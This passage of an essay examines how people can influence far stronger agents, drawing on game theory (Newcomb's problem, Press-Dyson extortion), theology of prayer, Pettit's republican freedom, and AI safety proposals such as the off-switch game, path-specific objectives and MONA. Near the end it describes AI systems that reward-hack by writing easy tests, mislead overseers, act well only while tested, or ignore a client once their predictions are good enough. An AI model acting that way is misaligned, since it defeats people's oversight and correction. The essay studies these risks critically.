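She would average $4.50 by writing 9 against an opponent that is right only half the time, so she would do better to write 5. Writing 9 would average $8.10 against an opponent that is right 90% of the time. A greedy demand is therefore safer for her when the predictor is more accurate.

Two comments on the post make the result seem less mysterious. One points out that a player could do just as well by showing her number and leaving the room. The machine's foresight has the same effect, since either way it has to respond to a choice she has already settled. Another observes that a rock resting on an accelerator pedal would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken, because the rock can't swerve and so its opponent has to.

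The rock example also shows that the stronger party doesn't have to respect the weaker one or learn anything from her to be influenced in this way. The stronger party only has to take her into account, as a driver does a wall.

### Newcomb's problem

In these games, a person influences a prediction by what she is going to do. Once the predictor has made its prediction, it may seem too late for her to influence it. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle invented by the physicist William Newcomb.

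A person has two boxes in front of her. One is open and contains $1,000, and the other is closed. She may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already decided what to put in the closed box. It put in $1,000,000 if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

According to causal decision theory, she should take both boxes. The money is either in the closed box or not, and nothing she does now can change that. Whatever the closed box contains, she will have $1,000 more if she takes the open box too. On this view she has no influence on the prediction, because causes don't work backwards in time.

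Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, she should take only the closed box. Suppose the predictor worked out what she would do by running an accurate model of her reasoning. The model then goes through the same reasoning as she does and reaches the same answer, much as two identical calculators show the same answer to the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both would show it. On this view, her decision also settles the model's answer, so the prediction depends on her choice even though she doesn't cause it.

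Both sides can agree that people who take one box end up richer. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor has chosen to reward people for being irrational.

The two theories also agree that, before the predictor studies her, she should make herself into someone who will take only the closed box if she can, because the predictor will notice and put the million in. She influences the predictor here through ordinary causation, which is enough for many real cases. An adviser that predicts its client's behavior every morning bases tomorrow's prediction partly on what she does today. The client can therefore influence later predictions even if causal decision theory is right and she cannot affect today's.

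The functional answer depends heavily on how the predictor works. If it modelled her reasoning, her reasoning influenced the prediction. But if it looked up how often people of her age and occupation take both boxes, it would have made the same prediction however she reasoned. She would then be like the business owner who can't move, and even functional decision theory would give her little reason to leave the $1,000.

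Her influence on the prediction is also limited because the predictor decided which choice to reward. It could just as easily have put the million in the box for people it expected to take both.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In Chicken, an opponent that adjusts to a person can lose to her. A result about the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that people who adjust can lose too. In that game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

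When the same two people play many rounds, game theorists had generally assumed that neither could force an unfair split on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can. The physicist Freeman Dyson and the computational scientist William Press found a family of "extortionate" strategies, each of which fixes a relation between the players' average scores. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) gives the general formula. With the points above and an extortion factor of 3, it becomes:

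extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

Both players can get 1 point a round by always defecting, so the formula compares what they gain above that level. However the opponent plays, the extortioner gains three times as much as she does. One way to enforce this is to choose at random each round, with chances that depend only on the round before:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
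|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

To see why this works, take each chance in the table and subtract 1 if the extortioner had just cooperated. The results are −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0. They show how much more or less likely the extortioner is to cooperate than it was in the round just played. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because its overall rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Each of the four numbers also equals 1/26 of the following quantity for that round:

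(extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1)

So this quantity must also average zero, which is the relation in the formula above. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so the relation holds whatever strategy she uses.

Suppose she adapts by trying different approaches and keeping whatever earns her most. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that her best reply is always to cooperate, and that this earns the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. If she always cooperates and the extortioner defects in a share d of the rounds, it averages 3 + 2d and she averages 3 − 3d. Putting these into the formula gives:

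2 + 2d = 3 × (2 − 3d), so d = 4/11

The extortioner therefore scores about 3.73, and she scores about 1.91. Her choices affect the amount they share, but not how they divide it.

### Refusing the split

She can do better only by recognizing the extortioner's strategy. If she stops adapting and always defects, both scores fall to 1. She loses 0.91 points a round, but the extortioner loses 2.73, and she may be able to hold out until it offers better terms. Press and Dyson say the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

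She could also play tit-for-tat, copying whatever the other player did in the last round. Tit-for-tat gives both players the same average score in a long game. If one player's gain must also be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so both players get 1. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players move in turn.

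Whether people refuse to give in to extortion seems to depend on the circumstances. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that the first laboratory test appeared to refute Press and Dyson's theory, perhaps because the players had too little time to learn. In a later experiment, described in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

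That result isn't encouraging for people who deal with machines. Someone who punishes an unfair person may hope to shame him or change his mind, but there is less point in trying this on a fixed program. However, extortion worked partly because the program was inflexible. An AI system that adapted to people might give in if enough of them refused.

Extortion also works less well when many players use it. In a discussion of the paper on the website Edge, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that as a strategy spreads through a population, the players using it increasingly meet each other. If two players each insist on gaining twice as much as the other, neither can gain anything. This might make extortion a poor strategy for AI systems that mostly deal with one another, but it doesn't protect people who deal with a single system that never deals with others like it.

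### Who can extort whom

An extortioner doesn't need to understand its opponent. The strategy in the table uses only the result of the last round, and Press and Dyson showed that having a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage. In principle, a person with a pencil and some dice could extort a superior intelligence that only adapted to maximise its own score.

This is essentially what happened in the number game, where the person fixed her demand and the machine adjusted. Understanding the other player better helps a player that can choose which strategy to commit to, but not one that only looks for the best reply. A superior intelligence would presumably notice this difference.

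Press drew a more hopeful conclusion from another strategy in the same family, which lets a player set the opponent's score whatever the opponent does. If both players use it, each controls only the other's score. Press suggests that they could make a treaty to set each other's scores at 3. If one player's score dropped, that player would lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, then restore it. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither can raise its own score.

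The treaty would give each side complete influence over what matters most to the other, even if one understood the other far better. However, this depends on the game giving both players the same two moves and the same points. A person and a superior intelligence would seldom be so evenly matched in what they could do to each other.

### What the leverage requires

A person can benefit from being predicted only if she knows it is happening. Someone who mistakes a perfect predictor for an ordinary driver has no reason to think that driving on is safe. A stronger party can therefore deny people this leverage by hiding how well it predicts them.

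In many games, she may also be unable to tell from the result whether she is playing against a superior being. In a later chapter, Brams considered the 57 two-by-two games in which the players disagree about which outcome is best. He gave a superior being several special powers, including the power to make threats, and found that none of them was effective in 31 of the games. The count doesn't show how often real situations resemble those games, and Brams says in the preface to *Superior Beings* that the book is "emphatically not a scientific work".

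To gain influence, a weaker party who knows she is being predicted must also be able to commit herself. Most people who resolved to drive straight at an oncoming car would lose their nerve, and a good predictor would foresee that. Groups can sometimes commit more firmly than individuals. For instance, a country could outlaw ransom payments, so that a kidnapper who foresaw that its officials would refuse to pay would have no reason to take hostages there. But a stronger party that can change what people want might be able to undo the commitment. Abizadeh notes that when outcomes follow someone's preferences, changing those preferences is a useful way to control the outcomes.

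The stronger party must also have something to lose. In Chicken, a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, and a Gizmodo article about playing against an all-knowing alien points out that the alien can still die. But an AI system with a backup copy might not mind a crash very much. If it preferred crashing to swerving, it would drive on, and a person who had committed to driving on would be the only one to suffer.

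Finally, the weaker party loses this leverage if the stronger party can choose which game to play. A commenter on the number game suggested that God would refuse to play Chicken or would change the payoffs. In 70 of Brams's 78 games, the person has no advantage of this kind over an omniscient player, so a stronger party would have many games to choose from.

The machine in the number game could also commit itself first. Suppose that before it meets anyone, it adopts a rule of writing 9 whatever it foresees, and proves to people that it will keep the rule. A person who wants money will then write 1. If she has already committed herself to writing 9, neither will get anything, but the machine may accept an occasional loss to keep its reputation with everyone else.

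## Influence that the stronger party permits and could withdraw

People who can't force a stronger party to take account of them may still influence it if it decides to listen. Open theists, a group of mostly Evangelical theologians, believe that God could have controlled everything but chose to listen to people instead. In process theology, God has no choice but to be affected by what people do. If open theists are right, people influence God only because God lets them. Someone whose AI system listens to her because its developer built it that way is in a similar position.

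### A God who chose to be open

Open theism takes its name from *The Openness of God*, a 1994 book by five authors. *The Function of Divine Self-Limitation in Open Theism* (Highfield, 2002), which criticises open theism, describes its God as living through time, learning new facts as they occur, and changing plans in response to people. In this view, God knows the past and present completely but can't know what a free person will decide. Clark Pinnock, one of the five, wrote that God depends on the world for information about it.

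People also influence the outcome. God's goal is for people to freely enter a loving relationship with God, and nothing guarantees that they will. William Hasker, another of the five, admitted that everyone might refuse but thought this could be overwhelmingly improbable. Universal refusal can be that improbable even if each person is very likely to refuse. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of accepting, independently of one another, the chance that all of them would refuse is about 0.004%. Each person would decide her own answer but have almost no effect on whether the whole project failed.

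Open theists say that having a choice lets God respond to people in more ways. A writer on the open theist website ReKnew (2019) objects that the God of process theology can't perform miracles or answer a prayer with a special intervention. Process theologians would reply that their God already tailors each offer to the person receiving it. But a God who can also intervene has more ways to act on what people say.

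People's influence on God is less secure if he limits himself by choice. Pinnock wrote that a God who is only self-limited "could at any time be un-limited". He meant this as an advantage over process theology. As Highfield points out, Pinnock didn't mention that people would then lose their freedom.

John Sanders, also one of the five, suggested that "self-restraint" might be a better term than "self-limitation", because God keeps all of God's power. Highfield thinks "restraint" is too weak, because God can't make people choose well and also leave them free. Both descriptions seem partly right. A mother who lends her daughter the car can't also decide where it goes, but she can ask for it back.

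Highfield's main objection is that self-limitation conflicts with the belief that God made everything from nothing. He argues that if people contribute something God doesn't control, then God and the world together amount to more than God alone. He suggests that a being God couldn't control would be a sort of second God. But this reasoning would rule out all mutual influence, since nothing people did could add to what God already had. An open theist could answer that God gives a person the power to speak without deciding what she says.

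A promise from the stronger party might make people's influence more secure. In *Problems with Oord’s Theodicy and Miracles*, Sanders recounts one reply to the complaint that God should have prevented some evil: God has promised to override creatures seldom or never. If God can't lie, such a promise is nearly as good as an inability to override them. However, "seldom" allows exceptions, and God would decide when to make one.

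The theologian Thomas Jay Oord rejects the view that God's self-limitation is voluntary, because God could then choose to end it. In *Who God Is*, Oord argues that love comes before power in God's nature and that this love can't control anyone, so God can't withdraw or override people's freedom. Oord calls this view "essential kenosis", from a Greek word for self-emptying.

Oord's view guarantees that people are free to act, but it doesn't clearly guarantee that they can influence God. He says God must love people but can choose how. A God who could never override a woman's decision might still answer her requests in many different loving ways, or decline them all.

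Open theists could also say that a relationship is better when both sides choose it. Most people would prefer a friend who stays by choice to one who cannot leave. That is a good reason to think God's choice to listen makes the relationship more valuable, but while that choice lasted, people would have the same influence on God as if God had to listen.

### Why a stronger friend might wait to be asked

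The philosopher Eleonore Stump gave a reason why God might let some things depend on people's requests. Stump (1979), in *Petitionary Prayer*, assumes a traditional God who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good. She begins with an argument that asking such a God for things is pointless. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. A perfectly good being makes the world better whenever it can, and never makes it worse if it can avoid doing so.
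2. An all-knowing and all-powerful being can do anything that is logically possible.
3. It is always logically possible for such a being to make the world better and to avoid making it worse.
4. So God always makes the world better and never makes it worse.
5. Whatever someone prays for would make the world either better or worse.
6. If it would make the world worse, God won't do it. If it would make the world better, God will do it even if nobody asks.
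7. So prayer changes nothing, and there is no point in it.

Aquinas answered that God's plan includes prayers as the causes of some events. Stump thinks this leaves out the important question of why God would include them.

Her own answer is that step 3 is false, because some good things are impossible unless people ask. God wants to be friends with people, and not even an all-powerful being can make someone love it freely. A friendship this unequal could also overwhelm the weaker friend in one of two ways. She may become a shadow of the stronger friend, with no tastes or will of her own. Or having so much power at her disposal may make her spoiled and tyrannical, like some members of royal families.

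Stump thinks asking protects people from both dangers. Someone who asks for help admits that she needs it, and she can't be sure of getting it, so she is less likely to take it for granted. To show how asking prevents domination, Stump describes a student who keeps putting off a paper. If the student asks for help planning the work, the teacher can give it without any problem. If the teacher instead phones the student at home with a ready-made schedule, the student may well say "Mind your own business", which Stump considers a healthy response. A student who meekly accepted the schedule would have taken a first step towards becoming the teacher's reflection.

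The teacher may have foreseen the request but still has to wait for it, like the adviser that already knew which plan its client would name.

Prayers for other people are harder to explain. Monica prayed for years that her son Augustine would become a Christian, although he hadn't asked for God's help. Stump compares her to a student who tells a teacher that a friend is in trouble. The teacher can now do a little more without meddling, but perhaps no more than try to get the friend to ask for help. According to Stump, God did this for Augustine by arranging his circumstances so that he finally and freely asked for salvation.

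Waiting to be asked has a weakness as a protection, because a stronger party can follow the rule perfectly and still decide when people will ask. The adviser in the example, which knew that its client would choose plan B on the day after payday, could wait until then and let her raise the subject herself. She would have made a real request, but at a time and in a mood that the adviser had picked.

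### Would a good friend wait?

The obvious objection is that a good God would help people who don't ask. Stump imagines a father with two children. One is healthy and often asks him for things. The other is so severely disabled that he doesn't know he has a father. If the father gives some things only on request, he does less for the child who needs him more. If he gives the second child everything unasked, it seems pointless to wait for the first child to ask. Stump answers that the father should meet the second child's needs and make it one of his first concerns to enable that child to ask.

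Stump also argues that a request can matter even if not everything depends on it. God might have saved Augustine without Monica's prayers, but it might have taken longer, or Augustine might not have become one of Christianity's great authorities. She admits that her account does little to explain prayers for the victims of an earthquake, since it is hard to see why a good God would wait to be asked before helping them, or why he would have allowed the earthquake.

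According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petitionary Prayer*, philosophers usually count a prayer as answered only if God does what it requested partly because of the prayer, and wouldn't have done so otherwise. In *God and Prayer*, Davison (2022) shows how demanding this definition is with the example of a mother of five whom God heals of terminal cancer because someone prayed for her. If nobody had prayed, God wouldn't have healed her, so making her healing depend on prayer must achieve enough good to justify leaving her ill if nobody prays.

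Davison surveys many suggestions about what this good could be, including friendship with God, gratitude, and greater human responsibility for the world. He concludes that each explains some prayers but none explains all of them. The suggestions are weakest when meeting one person's serious need depends on whether someone else prays.

He also discusses a second reading of Stump, on which God waits because it is right to respect people's freedom, whatever effect this has on them. That reading gives the weaker party a stronger position. A teacher who waits only because waiting helps students learn can stop when it no longer does, but one who thinks students are entitled to refuse help still has a reason to wait.

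Other philosophers set a weaker condition for a prayer to count as answered. Daniel Johnson suggests that the request may only need to be one of God's reasons for acting. He imagines being paralysed and stuck in a house, and wanting to take part in what God is doing. It might be enough for him that God took his request into account, even if God would have acted anyway, just as a player can be part of a team that would have won without her. People do value taking part in this way, but it is weaker influence than deciding the result, and someone who wants a particular outcome has reason to want more.

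Cohoe's *God, Causality, and Petitionary Prayer* (2014) shows that the argument Stump began with applies to other human actions as well as prayer. If God would do every good thing anyway, it would be just as pointless to dig a well or nurse a patient. Cohoe thinks the argument fails, and Davison reports Cohoe's view that prayer gives people a distinct way to cause things. The extended argument is still useful because it applies to any benevolent party that can do everything better than people can. If that party always acts first, people lose their influence over the world as well as over the party itself.

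### Real waiting and apparent waiting

Some benefits of asking might come merely from believing that requests matter. Isaac Choi made this point against another defence of prayer, and Davison compares the effect to a placebo. The point also applies to part of Stump's account. A student who believed that the teacher would help only on request might stay independent even if the teacher had planned to help without being asked.

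The pretence would be hard to keep up, though, because the student would eventually notice if help also arrived whenever they didn't ask. To protect the belief, the teacher would have to withhold help at least some of the time, and in those cases asking really would make a difference.

People who pray are in a worse position to check whether they had any influence. In an example Davison discusses, several people pray at 11:05 for a woman called Misty, and her back pain stops at exactly that time, though she doesn't know they are praying. God may have healed her because they asked, or for other reasons, or the pain may have ended naturally. Choi thinks the timing is good evidence that God answered. Davison doubts that people can know God's reasons well enough to say.

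Brian Embry describes a more modest kind of confidence. He imagines a rich benefactor who promises to help a woman where possible if she writes to ask. She could know that the benefactor helps her without knowing which pieces of good fortune came from him, but only if she has a reason to believe his promise.

An experiment may not show whether the stronger party listens. A 2006 randomised trial of heart-bypass patients found that those assigned to receive prayer recovered no better. However, researchers can't stop families from praying for patients in the comparison group, and a God with free will needn't treat the two groups differently just because an experimenter has. A superior intelligence could similarly recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended.

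### Pettit on influence and control

Stump thinks it can be healthy to depend on a stronger friend's willingness to help. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this kind of dependence makes people unfree.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit distinguishes influence from control. A person influences a process if she makes a difference to it, and controls it if she uses that influence to push it in a direction she wants. A drunk who wanders into the road influences the traffic, while a police officer directing the cars controls it. Pettit adds that for people to control their government, their influence must be "unconditioned", meaning that it doesn't depend on the willingness of the government or anyone else to go along with it.

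Pettit discusses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* in *Just Freedom* (2014). Torvald has great legal power over his wife Nora, but he dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes. Pettit considers her unfree because she can do these things only as long as Torvald allows it.

He offers two rough tests. People pass the "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. They pass the "tough luck test" if someone who loses a political decision can put it down to bad luck and needn't suspect that a hostile will is working against people like her.

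A benevolent listener could easily fail both tests. Suppose an adviser has full control of its client's savings but asks for her opinion every morning. If she softens her complaints for fear that it will stop asking, the adviser fails the eyeball test, however kind it is. If it ignores her one morning, she can't tell whether it had a good reason or has turned against her. Stump similarly says that unanswered prayers may tempt people to see God as an "implacable enemy".

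Stump thinks uncertainty about getting help keeps people from being spoiled, while Pettit would see in the same uncertainty a person at another's mercy. They may both be right, since Stump is asking what makes someone a good friend and Pettit is asking what makes a person free. But the uncertainty helps the weaker party only if the stronger one really is a friend.

Pettit doesn't object to every use of power over someone. A man who wants to drink less might give his friend the key to his drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes when she refuses him a drink tonight, but on his terms. A client could hand her savings to an adviser in the same way, provided that somebody could make the adviser return them, but nobody could do that if the adviser were stronger than everyone else put together.

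### Does it matter what the stronger party could do?

Critics reply that a possibility can't make someone unfree if it will almost certainly never happen. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is far stronger and more intelligent than his neighbours. He could rule them, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone. Kramer thinks the giant's ability to rule his neighbours doesn't make them less free.

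Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could meet Pettit's standard. A large enough group of neighbours could always overpower any one person, whatever the law was. If that power alone made her unfree, everyone would always be unfree. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied in 2018 that people who could form a group aren't yet an agent with power over anyone. That reply is less reassuring about a single superior intelligence, which wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

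Niko Kolodny agrees that the mere possibility of interference can't be the problem. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the objection in cases like Nora's is to being another person's inferior. This explains why she might still have a complaint if Torvald were perfectly reliable. The argument's implications are less clear for God, since few believers resent being God's inferiors, and for a machine, since Kolodny is concerned with relations between people.

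The critics are right that influence can be very valuable even if someone could end it. For most purposes, influence that is 99.9% likely to continue is nearly as good as influence that can't be withdrawn. But that probability is hard to know. Nora had lived with Torvald for eight years and still didn't foresee that he would turn on her as soon as her secret threatened his reputation. A person who understands the stronger party far less well than Nora understood her husband has little basis for a figure like 99.9%.

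### What AI developers say

AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, prohibits models from steering users to advance the models' own agenda. It counts selective emphasis as a form of steering, along with manipulation and hiding relevant facts. The adviser that described the losses under plan B at length would have broken this rule.

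In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by means that bypass their reason. It suggests that Claude treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This test would catch many kinds of manipulation, but it would miss the adviser that openly chose five true facts and foresaw where they would lead.

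The constitution also gives very high priority to letting people oversee and correct AI systems. Claude may disagree openly, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic makes the final decision on these matters through its official processes. OpenAI similarly ranks its own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and ranks those businesses' instructions above instructions from users.

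An ordinary user has much less influence than "human oversight" might suggest. She can correct a model during a conversation, within limits that others have set, but only the company can retrain it. The company could also rewrite its rules, and even if it published the new version, she couldn't tell from a few conversations whether the model was following either version. In Pettit's terms, her influence would be unconditioned only if someone outside the company, such as a court, could enforce the rules for her.

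Researchers have also looked for ways to give a system its own reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that isn't sure what a person wants. Suppose an AI adviser thinks a plan has a 60% chance of gaining its client £10 and a 40% chance of losing her £10, and the client knows which will happen. If the adviser goes ahead without asking, she gains £2 on average. If it lets her stop the plan when it would lose money, she gains £6 on average, so an adviser that cares about her savings should let her decide.

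That reason to wait weakens as the adviser's predictions improve. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, waiting raises the average only from £9.80 to £9.90. If the client also makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, waiting lowers the average to about £9.70, and the adviser does better by ignoring her. An adviser that understood her perfectly would need a different reason to wait, such as the entitlement to refuse help that Davison found in Stump.

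### Removing the reason to change people

Other proposals are meant to stop a system from gaining anything by changing a person's preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt propose that designers mark some parts of the world, such as a user's opinions, as "delicate". Training then rewards the system for its effects on the world, except those it produces by changing the delicate parts.

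Suppose a system's reward R depends on its action a and on the user's tastes θ, which its action can change. An ordinary system looks for the action with the highest value of R(a, θ(a)). A path-specific one looks for the highest value of:

R(a, θ(a₀))

If a₀ is a default action, θ(a₀) is the tastes the user would have had if the system had taken it. Suppose a jazz lover would rate pop 2 out of 10 now, but 8 once an app had changed her tastes. She would rate repeats of the same few jazz recordings 5. The ordinary app plays pop because it predicts a rating of 8. The path-specific app scores pop at 2, so it repeats the jazz.

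The method removes the incentive to change her, but the app might still change her by accident. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this. Their approach is safest when the delicate part tends to stay as it is unless something deliberately changes it, and people's tastes may not be that stable. The method also gives the system no credit for helping someone improve her preferences, as is true of judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it.

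The designers decide what counts as delicate and what the default is. They can change both, and the listener couldn't easily tell if they did. Her tastes might drift towards pop under either app, but only one of the apps would gain from it.

A later method, MONA (Farquhar et al., 2025), limits how far ahead a system has a reason to plan. An overseer scores each step by whether it looks likely to turn out well, and the system gets no reward for what happens afterwards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write easy tests that its program would pass, but under MONA it didn't, because it got no later reward for making the tests easy.

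A system trained this way would have no incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist to gain his approval the next day. Unlike a system that optimizes only for today's clicks, it could also avoid clickbait if the overseer foresaw readers' later disappointment. But the overseer has to understand where each step leads, which gets harder as the system becomes better than people at predicting consequences. The system could also still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

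Developers may be tempted to abandon such a method because it gives up the rewards of long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. If they went back to ordinary training, the system might give a user the same answers for months before it had any reason to treat her differently.
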